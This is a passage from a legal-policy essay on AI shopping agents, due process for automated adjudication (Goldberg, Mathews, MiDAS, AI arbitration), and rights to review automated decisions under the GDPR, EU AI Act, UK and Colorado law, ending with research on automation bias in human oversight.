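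The appeals court lifted that ban on 4 August, after concluding that the user, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) explained that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions, and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Under Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary customers might have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but Smith found this harm rather abstract because the customers had chosen to use the assistant.

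This was a narrow victory for Perplexity. The opinion applies only to anti-hacking law and the facts of this case, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

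Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, complaining that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

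Security is a fair reason to check an agent, but Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which sounds more like a commercial worry. Perplexity has argued that Amazon is really protecting its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more than they came for.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Retailers can likewise opt out of Amazon's own feature that sends an agent to buy from their websites, The Information reports. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app advertises the restaurant to the public and can damage its reputation by delivering cold food. Muse is more like a friend sent with a shopping list, whom few shops would turn away.

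Shefska distinguishes between checking an AI agent and refusing it because it makes the customer a better negotiator, but doesn't think every business should have to negotiate with every agent. A dealership that would give a human shopper a written price should need a compelling operational or security reason to withhold it from the shopper's authorised agent. This seems right, and is close to the rule for powers of attorney.

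An agent has to identify itself before anyone can check it, and a business can then use that identification to block it or quote a higher price. Any rule that requires agents to identify themselves should therefore also ban businesses from treating the agents' users worse. It also matters who checks the agents. Walmart is developing a system that gives approved shopping agents access to its inventory, according to Shefska. If businesses alone decide which agents to approve, they could admit only the weak negotiators.

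The AI AGENT Act's right of access covers only large online platforms, even though tenants can't change landlords as easily as shoppers can change shops. If the landlord accepted only the platform's agents, each household would have to either use an agent that the landlord pays for or bargain alone with the pricing agent. A fairer rule would require any business that negotiates through an AI agent to accept an authorised agent from the other side. A landlord who objected could go back to having a person handle renewals.

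## Notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker

Some disputes end up in front of a decision-maker, however well an agent bargains. Suppose a family moves out and the landlord keeps $1,200 of their deposit for a warped floor, which the family blames on a leaking radiator. The automated adjudicator compares photographs from the start and end of the lease and rules for the landlord four minutes later.

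Nobody told the family what the landlord had claimed or showed them the photographs, and they had no chance to mention the radiator. They have a good complaint even if the ruling is right, as it may well be. American courts worked out most of the rules on notice and hearings in cases where a government agency wanted to take a benefit away from someone.

### What *Goldberg* requires

In the 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments on seven days' notice. A caseworker explained the problem in person and by letter. The recipient could reply in writing but couldn't speak to the official who made the decision, and a proper hearing came only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before stopping payments, because a family wrongly taken off welfare might have nothing to live on while it waited.

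The hearing didn't have to resemble a trial, but the recipient was entitled to:

- timely notice, with detailed reasons for stopping the payments
- access to the evidence against her, and a chance to question hostile witnesses
- a chance to present her own evidence and arguments orally, with a lawyer if she could find one
- a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with a short statement of reasons
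- an impartial decision-maker who had played no part in the original decision

Justice Hugo Black predicted in dissent that requiring a hearing before welfare payments stop would hurt the poor. He expected the government to investigate applicants for longer before paying them if it couldn't easily stop later. Expensive deposit hearings could similarly hurt tenants, because landlords might demand bigger deposits or turn away people who look risky.

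Constitutional due process binds governments, so the family couldn't use *Goldberg* against a company the landlord had hired. If the lease requires private arbitration, the family has to rely on the contract, the provider's own rules and federal arbitration law, which lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrator was evidently partial or refused to hear important evidence. A city that used the same software to decide benefit claims would have to meet the constitutional standard. *Goldberg* still describes a fair hearing well in any setting, because leaving out any item on the list makes a particular kind of mistake more likely.

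### A notice that left out the accusation

Michigan's MiDAS system sent people notices without the information they needed. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used it to detect benefit fraud. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to reply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. One question asked, yes or no, whether the claimant had lied to get benefits. Giving the wrong answer or failing to return the form automatically led to a finding of fraud.

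According to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS flagged claimants for fraud without giving them the reason, and no human took part in the finding. It also found fraud automatically if someone reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something. A woman who earned $6,000 in January, lost her job and truthfully reported no income in March would have met that test. She could have explained the difference in one sentence if the notice had shown both figures, but she could only answer a question about lying with a denial.

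MiDAS sent the questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, which someone who has found a new job has little reason to check. That is hard to reconcile with the rule in *Mullane* that notice should be sent the way someone who really wanted to inform the recipient would send it.

The humans working around the system couldn't do much for claimants. When people phoned the collections department to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and dial a different number, because the agency didn't allow transfers between its phone lines. The head of the team that wrote the forms could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave people due process. Both details come from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court held that the forms did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud,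 but left the question of how much this had harmed most of the plaintiffs for trial. It also rejected an argument by two of the private contractors behind MiDAS that the Constitution didn't apply to them.

The agency had turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after its staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The plaintiffs alleged that more than 93% of its findings were wrong. But the agency's supervisors won in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. American officials are personally liable only for breaking rules that earlier cases had already made clear, so the ruling doesn't mean that MiDAS was fair.

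Gilman argues in a Harvard law journal that due process and other existing protections are inadequate against automated welfare-fraud detection. The supervisors' victory, ten years after the launch, supports this argument only with regard to enforcement. The standard itself was adequate, since the first thing *Goldberg* requires is a notice that explains the accusation.

A decent notice to the family with the warped floor would state the $1,200 claim, attach the photographs and the repair bill, and explain how and by when to answer. An AI system could write one for every dispute, in whatever language the family speaks, at almost no cost. The notice should also go directly to the family. In agency law, telling an agent something usually counts as telling the principal, which works when the agent is a solicitor who will call the client. An AI representative might receive the claim and answer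 it a second later, and the family would learn of it only from the ruling.

### Seeing the evidence and answering it

An AI adjudicator may add its own evidence to the photographs. It might look up the price of oak flooring, or use a record of how often tenants in similar flats cause damage. If the decision has to rest on evidence that both sides could contest, the adjudicator must disclose this evidence before it rules.

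The family can't cross-examine a photograph. They could ask the adjudicator why it blamed them and not the radiator, but a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. It would be better for the operator to run the case again with the radiator's repair history included, or with the photographs in a different order, and show both sides whether the result changes. This isn't possible with a human judge, who will remember the first ruling.

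In *Goldberg*, the Court required oral hearings because many welfare recipients couldn't write well and because they couldn't adjust a written statement to what the decision-maker seemed to care about. By that reasoning, an AI adjudicator that talks with the family and asks follow-up questions might be better than a human who reads a form. The Court also refused to let caseworkers present the recipients' side, since they had usually gathered the facts against the recipients. The family has a similar reason not to leave its case to an agent from a platform funded by the landlord's fees.

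The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator lets the parties respond at some stages but not at others. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties check summaries of their submissions and can then comment on the software's overview of the case, which includes a timeline and the main issues. The software then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which the human arbitrator can revise, but the parties see neither the analyses nor the draft. A builder could therefore correct the date of a delivery but could not answer a later remark that his invoices look unreliable.

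Judges don't usually show parties their drafts, and parties who saw one might reargue the whole case. But some Californian courts publish tentative rulings before a hearing so that lawyers can focus on the points that trouble the judge. Sharing a draft seems even more useful when software writes it, because a busy arbitrator may find a fluent draft hard to reject. Each side could get the analysis of the issues and one page in which to respond.

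Both parties must agree to use the AI Arbitrator. It still handles only construction disputes, though the law firm Dechert expected it to take on other kinds later in 2026. The Association reports early results of cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. The tool had not produced any awards by March, so these figures can't rest on much experience. Two construction companies that choose this procedure are also in a very different position from tenants who find it in their lease.

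### Reasons that someone could check

In the Quebec case *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided in April 2026, a court annulled an arbitral award over its AI-generated reasoning. The sole arbitrator had used an AI tool that invented every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment on this ground.

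The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had handed part of his job to the software, not because the award was wrong. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the challengers also attacked a 90-day notice period in the contract. The court answered that an arbitrator's legal error is no ground for annulment, and that the notice period was valid anyway. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court stressed that written reasons help people trust the process, and it accepted that minor use of AI might not invalidate an award.

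The invented citations made the problem easy to spot, but an AI adjudicator with real citations could still give reasons that are no use to the loser. "The evidence as a whole favours the landlord" would fit any case the landlord won. "The warping begins two metres from the radiator, and the floor beside the radiator is dry" is much better, because the family can measure the distance and may be able to show it is wrong. A good rule would require an adjudicator's reasons to be specific enough for someone to disprove them.

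### When a hearing is worth its cost

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court had to decide whether people on disability benefits also needed a hearing before the payments stopped. Officials had concluded from George Eldridge's medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire that he was no longer disabled. He could get a hearing afterwards, but people typically waited more than a year for the final decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

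1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help
3. the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so the Court thought losing them was generally less desperate than losing welfare. Decisions about disability relied mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, and seldom on a witness's honesty, and hearings for everyone would have been expensive. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed.

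To illustrate the test, suppose the company behind the landlord's adjudicator decides 10,000 deposit disputes a year for many landlords and gets 8% of them wrong. A hearing before a human would cut the error rate to 3%. A wrong decision costs the loser $1,200 on average, and a hearing costs $90. The company could hold a hearing in every case or only when someone asks. Suppose people ask in 1,500 cases, and those cases contain 600 of the 800 errors, because people who have been wronged are more likely to complain. Under either system, hearings remove five of every eight errors in the cases heard.

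| | Hearings for all | Hearings on request |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hearings | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors corrected | 500 | 375 |
| Losses avoided | $600,000 | $450,000 |
| Cost of hearings | $900,000 | $135,000 |
| Net result | −$300,000 | +$315,000 |

Hearings on request are clearly better by this measure. Extending them to the other 8,500 cases would cost $765,000 and correct 125 more errors, so the company would spend $6,120 to fix each $1,200 mistake. Holding a hearing in every case would break even only at $60 per hearing.

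The result depends on people knowing they can ask for a hearing. If a vague notice halved both the requests and the errors they reveal, the net benefit would fall to $157,500. The company would save $67,500 on hearings, while the people it had wronged would bear the losses from the errors that went uncorrected. A company that pays for hearings but not for its mistakes therefore has a financial incentive to write vague notices.

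Error rates can also mislead, depending on which cases are counted. In Eldridge's case, the two sides cited reversal rates from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of decisions appealed to a hearing. In the deposit example, the 375 corrections are 25% of the cases heard and 3.75% of all cases. Neither figure includes the 200 errors in cases where nobody asked for a hearing.

The calculation should count the $1,200 as a loss, even though the other side gains whatever one side wrongly loses, because it should give a landlord no credit for money it had no right to keep. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the Court adapted the *Mathews* test to disputes between private parties by including the opponent's interest. But Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer argue in *The New Due Process* that a debt collector has no legitimate interest in a judgment without the proof that the law requires, and the same reasoning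 should apply to the landlord.

### What the calculation leaves out

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, objected in 1976 that *Mathews* "conceives of the values of procedure too narrowly". *Mathews* treats a hearing as a way to find errors and gives no weight to a person's dignity or to the value of being heard. A tenant who loses but is told "we looked at your photographs, and here is why we disagree" has still received something of value, which the table does not include.

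If a hearing were worth $30 to each person regardless of the result, hearings for all would break even. But most people who care that much about being heard will ask for a hearing if they know they can, so hearings on request would give them most of this benefit at a much lower cost.

The objection becomes more important as the software improves. Suppose a new model gets only 2% of deposit disputes wrong, with its errors distributed as before. Human hearings would then introduce more mistakes than they removed, and the *Mathews* test would justify abolishing them even if they were free. For simple disputes this could happen fairly soon. Anyone who still wanted a human to hear the family would need an argument like Mashaw's.

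Psychologists have some evidence that people value being heard for its own sake. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had students work towards a target that an experimenter set. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

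This supports Mashaw, but a cynical operator could also use it. A comment box that nobody reads might improve a company's satisfaction scores, so those scores can't be the test of whether people got a real hearing.

A further question is whether speaking to software counts as being heard. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked ordinary people to assess descriptions of legal proceedings. People thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. The preference for humans was linked mainly to beliefs about how accurate and thorough the decision was, and less to distinctively human qualities. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), by Yalcin and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,822 people, who expected algorithmic judges to be faster and cheaper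 but trusted human judges more. Trust in algorithms was especially low for emotionally complicated cases.

Deposit disputes are mostly about money and the condition of the property, so they may be among the easier cases for people to accept a machine deciding. But these participants were reading about imaginary disputes, before most of them had much experience of capable AI, and their views may have changed since, in either direction. A survey in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who don't. Using AI may build trust, or people who trust it may use it more. These professionals are also not the people whose deposits are at stake. It would be more informative to ask people who have just lost a real case to an AI adjudicator whether they felt heard.

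If some people want a quick answer and others want a person to hear their case, an operator could let them choose between an AI hearing the same day and a human hearing in three weeks. That would respect Mashaw's point without forcing a $90 hearing on someone who would rather not spend an afternoon on it.

### People who never ask

Hearings held only on request don't correct the 200 errors in cases where nobody asks for one. In a September 2026 article, Marcus and colleagues argue that this problem has become typical of American civil courts. In most cases now, a bank, debt buyer, corporate landlord or government agency, nearly always with a lawyer, faces an individual without one. These individuals formally get everything on the *Goldberg* list, but many never turn up, and others don't know which facts matter.

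The article proposes what it calls "mediated adversarialism". People would keep the right to tell their own story and contest the other side's before a neutral judge, and courts would take on two more duties. Judges would ask about important facts that an unrepresented person fails to mention, an idea from Judge Henry Friendly. Courts would also check their own decisions for recurring errors, as Mashaw proposed for government agencies in 1974.

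For example, a tenant who withholds rent over a broken boiler may lose because she never says that she told the landlord about it. A passive judge would rule against her, but an active one would ask whether she had told him and explain how to submit her emails as evidence. *Turner v. Rogers*, the child-support case, supports the active approach, since the state should have given Turner a form asking about his ability to pay, which his case depended on.

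Courts in Los Angeles receive about 30,000 requests a year for judgments against people who haven't responded to a debt lawsuit. Court staff spend a few minutes on each request checking that the debt collector has filed the documents California requires, and they miss some problems. An AI tool called Default Assistant, which does the same check, began handling live cases in 2026. Marcus and colleagues expect that it could make the check almost free, in which case the *Mathews* test would favour requiring the check. This use of AI is appealing because it protects people who have no representative and may not know they have been sued.

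New York goes further in eviction cases. Tenants there often settle in a courthouse corridor minutes before a hearing, sometimes believing that the landlord's lawyer works for the court. Under a 2019 law, a judge may not approve a settlement with an unrepresented tenant unless it adequately addresses the tenant's claims and defences. A judge applying that rule to the building's 5% deal would have had to ask what the top-floor households were getting for their heating claims.

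The main practical weakness of active judging is that busy human judges don't have time for it. An AI adjudicator would have time to ask everyone in all 10,000 disputes whether they reported the problem, when, and to whom. It may therefore be easier to make an AI adjudicator active than a human judge.

But helping one side can threaten neutrality. A New York judge who rejects a settlement because the tenant has a strong defence, and explains why, has practically told the tenant how to win. New York courts have sometimes ruled that judges went too far in comparable situations. An AI adjudicator could reduce this risk by asking both sides a published list of questions, such as "When did you first notice the leak, and whom did you tell?", which is hard to object to. Saying "You may want to argue that the landlord neglected the radiator" is advice, and should come from the tenant's own representative.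 Because a fixed list steers people away from the story they wanted to tell, it should end with an open question.

Mashaw's own 1974 distinction between agencies and courts would exclude much of this. He argued that an agency's job is to carry out a policy, so it fails if it denies benefits to a disabled person who filled in the form badly. A court's job, in his view, is to settle disputes, so the system has still worked if a debtor forgets to mention that the debt is too old to enforce. Marcus and colleagues reply that legislatures increasingly tell courts which outcomes count as errors, as California and New York have done. Where no law does so, the disagreement remains. But Mashaw's argument depends on people having had a fair chance to speak for themselves, so it is weak for tenants who never chose the forum and didn't know what to say in it.

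### Judges with a stake in the result

During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried people for alcohol offences. He earned $12 in fees for convicting a man named Ed Tumey and would have earned nothing for acquitting him. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction even though the evidence against Tumey was strong. The test was whether the arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position, regardless of whether the mayor had actually given in to temptation.

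The Court later applied this in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) to a mayor who kept none of the money himself, but whose village relied on fines for much of its income. It added that the possibility of a new trial before another judge did not solve the problem, because people are entitled to a neutral judge the first time.

Before *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) reached the Supreme Court, a West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies. Ahead of the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he should not have heard the case, because the risk of bias was too great when someone with a stake in an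 imminent case had so much influence over who would decide it. The Court did not find that Benjamin was actually biased. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts listed 40 questions about where the line was, starting with how much money is too much.

The landlord's adjudicator raises similar concerns. The software wouldn't benefit from $12, but the company that runs it wants its contract renewed, which puts the company in much the same position as the village in *Ward*. Similar conflicts already occur with human arbitrators. In 2009 the National Arbitration Forum, which handled large numbers of credit-card debts, agreed to stop taking consumer cases after Minnesota sued it over undisclosed ties to the debt-collection industry.

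The landlord also chose the adjudicator, knowing that deposit disputes were coming. Massey's chief executive could only guess how Benjamin would vote, but a landlord could test five competing products on last year's disputes and hire the one that would have let it keep the most money. The American Arbitration Association already offers a Resolution Simulator, based on the AI Arbitrator, that predicts how an arbitrator might view a case before anyone files it. Such a tool can save people from bringing hopeless claims, but a company with hundreds of disputes will learn far more from it than a tenant with one.

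Tuning is worse than either of these, because a customer who can change the adjudicator's instructions writes part of its reasoning, which no election donor gets to do for a judge. For example, the landlord could ask the company to treat any mark longer than five centimetres as damage unless the tenant proves otherwise.

An ordinary accuracy check may not reveal this. If the 800 errors in the deposit example fall equally on landlords and tenants, each group wrongly loses $480,000 a year. If tuning makes all 800 fall on tenants, they lose $960,000, but the error rate is still 8% and the *Mathews* calculation gives the same result. An auditor would have to count the errors against each group as well as the total.

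*Tumey* and *Caperton* limit governments, but arbitration law contains a weaker version of the same rule. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the Supreme Court set aside an award because an arbitrator had not disclosed that one of the parties had paid him about $12,000 for earlier consulting work. More recently, in *Vento Motorcycles, Inc. v. United Mexican States*, Ontario's Court of Appeal set aside an award because of justifiable doubts about the impartiality of one of the three arbitrators (Plotkin, 2026). The court did so even though the other two were honest, so a decision drafted by a tuned adjudicator may also be open to challenge even if an honest human signs it.

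Courts decide cases against the governments that fund them, but judges are protected because their pay doesn't depend on how the government fares. The building could have a similar arrangement. A fee on every lease could fund the adjudicator for a fixed term, the tenants could choose it from a list that neither side controls, and anyone in a dispute could read its instructions. The landlord might reasonably object to paying for a service it can't cancel. But if it could cancel whenever it lost too often, the family with the warped floor would have little reason to believe that the adjudicator decided their case on the photographs.

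## Review, appeal and remedy

Even an adjudicator that neither side controls will get some cases wrong. Suppose it blamed the family for the warped floor when the radiator really had leaked. To get their $1,200 back, they need someone to look at the case again who has the power to change the result. Companies and lawmakers often promise "human oversight" in such cases, but people use the phrase for at least four arrangements:

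- A human in the process takes part before a decision is final, whether or not anyone asks.
- A human reviewer looks at a decision again because the person affected has asked.
- An appeal body is separate from whoever made the decision and can replace it.
- A remedy undoes the result, for example by returning the money.

Say the company behind the adjudicator pays an employee to approve every ruling before it goes out. She reads the ruling about the floor, agrees with it and clicks "approve". The company can truthfully advertise that a human checks every case, but the family can't ask her to look at the radiator's repair history, no outside body will hear them, and nobody can make the landlord pay.

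Each of the other arrangements can also exist without the rest. A colleague of the employee might review the case using the same instructions and photographs. An ombudsman might side with the family but only have the power to recommend that the landlord pay. A company could provide a remedy without a human handling the case, by automatically refunding any deduction under $50 that a tenant disputes. Standing requires a way to contest a decision and get it changed, so the family needs a review or an appeal, and a remedy if they win.

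### The law in December 2026

Four new or recently amended laws give people some of these protections. Three are in force, at least according to their text, and Colorado's takes effect in January.

| Law | Who can use it, and against whom | Which decisions | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | The person the decision is about, against the organisation that decides or, sometimes, scores them | Significant decisions by software alone | A ban with exceptions; where contract or consent is the exception, human review, a say and a way to contest |
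| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The person affected, against the organisation using the AI | Significant decisions that rely on a listed high-risk system, even if a human makes them | An explanation |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | The person the decision is about, against the organisation responsible | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a say, human review and a way to contest |
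| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | The consumer, against the business using the software | Adverse decisions on homes, jobs, loans and similar matters that software materially influenced | An explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |

None of the four creates a new appeal body for these decisions. Under Article 22 and the UK law, the organisation that made the decision provides the human review, and in Colorado the business picks the reviewer.

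### A credit score can be a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the building were in Germany, the landlord might use the lease to claim the contract exception. It would have to show that automation was necessary, which is hard to believe when people have always been able to settle deposit disputes without it.

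A landlord might instead have an employee sign each decision, so that software never decided alone. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, reported negatively on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap, because SCHUFA could deny being the decision-maker, while the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

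The judges closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them. If a manager rejected prospective tenants mainly because of another company's risk score, that score would count as an automated decision by the company, as SCHUFA's did. But an applicant would struggle to show how heavily the manager had relied on it.

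In a later Austrian case, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* says the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the agency pleads trade secrecy, an authority or court can see the information and weigh both sides' interests. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. For the family, that could mean learning whether the radiator's repair history would have made a difference.

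People can also complain to a data protection authority or sue, and can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the law. The authorities and courts are separate bodies with real power, but they mainly decide whether an organisation handled data lawfully. An authority could find that the adjudicator's company had broken Article 22 without deciding who warped the floor.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it, partly by letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's AI Act amendments have passed, but according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on the other parts is expected only in the first half of 2027.

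### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions than Article 22 but gives people weaker rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including some that apply the law to facts in alternative dispute resolution. The deposit adjudicator is probably one of these, but the pricing agent probably isn't on the list.

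It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new timetable delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the Act's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave that date before the amendment.

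A company could object that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in the delayed part, so no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The family could answer that Annex III already lists the systems. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also attribute the unexpected difficulty of compliance to late technical standards and slow national preparations, but a company can explain why a tenant lost her deposit without a technical standard. The family's reading seems better, because legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 could have named it. Until a court agrees, the family would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

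### Britain drops the ban

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Organisations may now let software alone make most significant decisions, provided they offer the four safeguards in the table. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). A narrower ban still covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose an existing right where other decisions are concerned.

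The safeguards apply only when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. A minister told Parliament that the old rules had led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Under the new wording, an employee who clicks "approve" without thinking doesn't count as meaningful involvement. But if an employee considers the evidence properly and still makes a mistake, the family loses its right under this law to a human review. The law treats human involvement in the original decision as a substitute for human review on request, although the two protect people in different ways.

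Many organisations also misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers and found that many who automate recruitment were probably relying on software alone for decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are deciding won't tell applicants that they can ask for human review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that other rules may still require human review when Article 22 doesn't.

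### Colorado's commercially reasonable review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any decision in which software was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, so a business can't avoid the law by adding a human. The bill also sets good requirements for the reviewer, who must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and know the main factors behind the software's output. She may not simply default to that output. The employee who approved the floor ruling would not meet these requirements if she had read only the ruling.

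The remedy is much weaker. A business must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and consumers get no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the business 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the state's law department would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

The law covers home leases, but it might not help much in the tenants' building. A refusal to renew would count as an adverse outcome. An 8% increase for everyone probably wouldn't, because the law compares a consumer's price with what similar consumers pay. It is doubtful whether the law covers a deposit ruling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company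 x.AI delays it.

### The case for a human decision

People have several reasons for wanting a human to decide. A human may notice something that nobody designed the software to look for, such as rust under the radiator in the corner of a photograph. She may see that a sensible rule gives an absurd result in a particular case. She is also answerable for her decision, so she may take more care. And some people think it is degrading to lose a home or a job without anyone having considered them.

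Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers such arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concludes that none of them supports a general right. Humans are often less accurate than a good statistical tool. They also rely on stereotypes, and the reasons they give may have little to do with why they decided as they did. Many human officials decide without hearing from anyone, while a designer can build a hearing into an automated process. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". When a calibrated adjudicator is 90% sure that tenants caused the damage, they did so in about nine out of ten such cases. This right would also protect due process and privacy and guard against discrimination.

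Research on people working with AI gives Huq some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so adding a human probably improves the answer in fewer tasks today.

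Huq is convincing about who should decide first, but it is little comfort to a family who lost $1,200 that the adjudicator is right 92% of the time. They can't test its calibration with one case, and the company has the data on the others. A review would look at the decision about their own floor. The reviewer might not have to be human, since a different model with access to the repair history could catch the mistake if it didn't tend to make the same errors as the first. A human is more useful when the family's complaint is that the rule itself is unreasonable, provided she has the authority to set it aside.

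### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, doubts that human oversight works even when the law requires it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a bad recommendation. In his view, the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can point to the human instead of showing that its software works. The frontline employee is also easy to blame when something goes wrong.

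In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing ratings they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of those ratings wrong on purpose. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the "AI" was right | When the "AI" was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
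| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the "AI" was.

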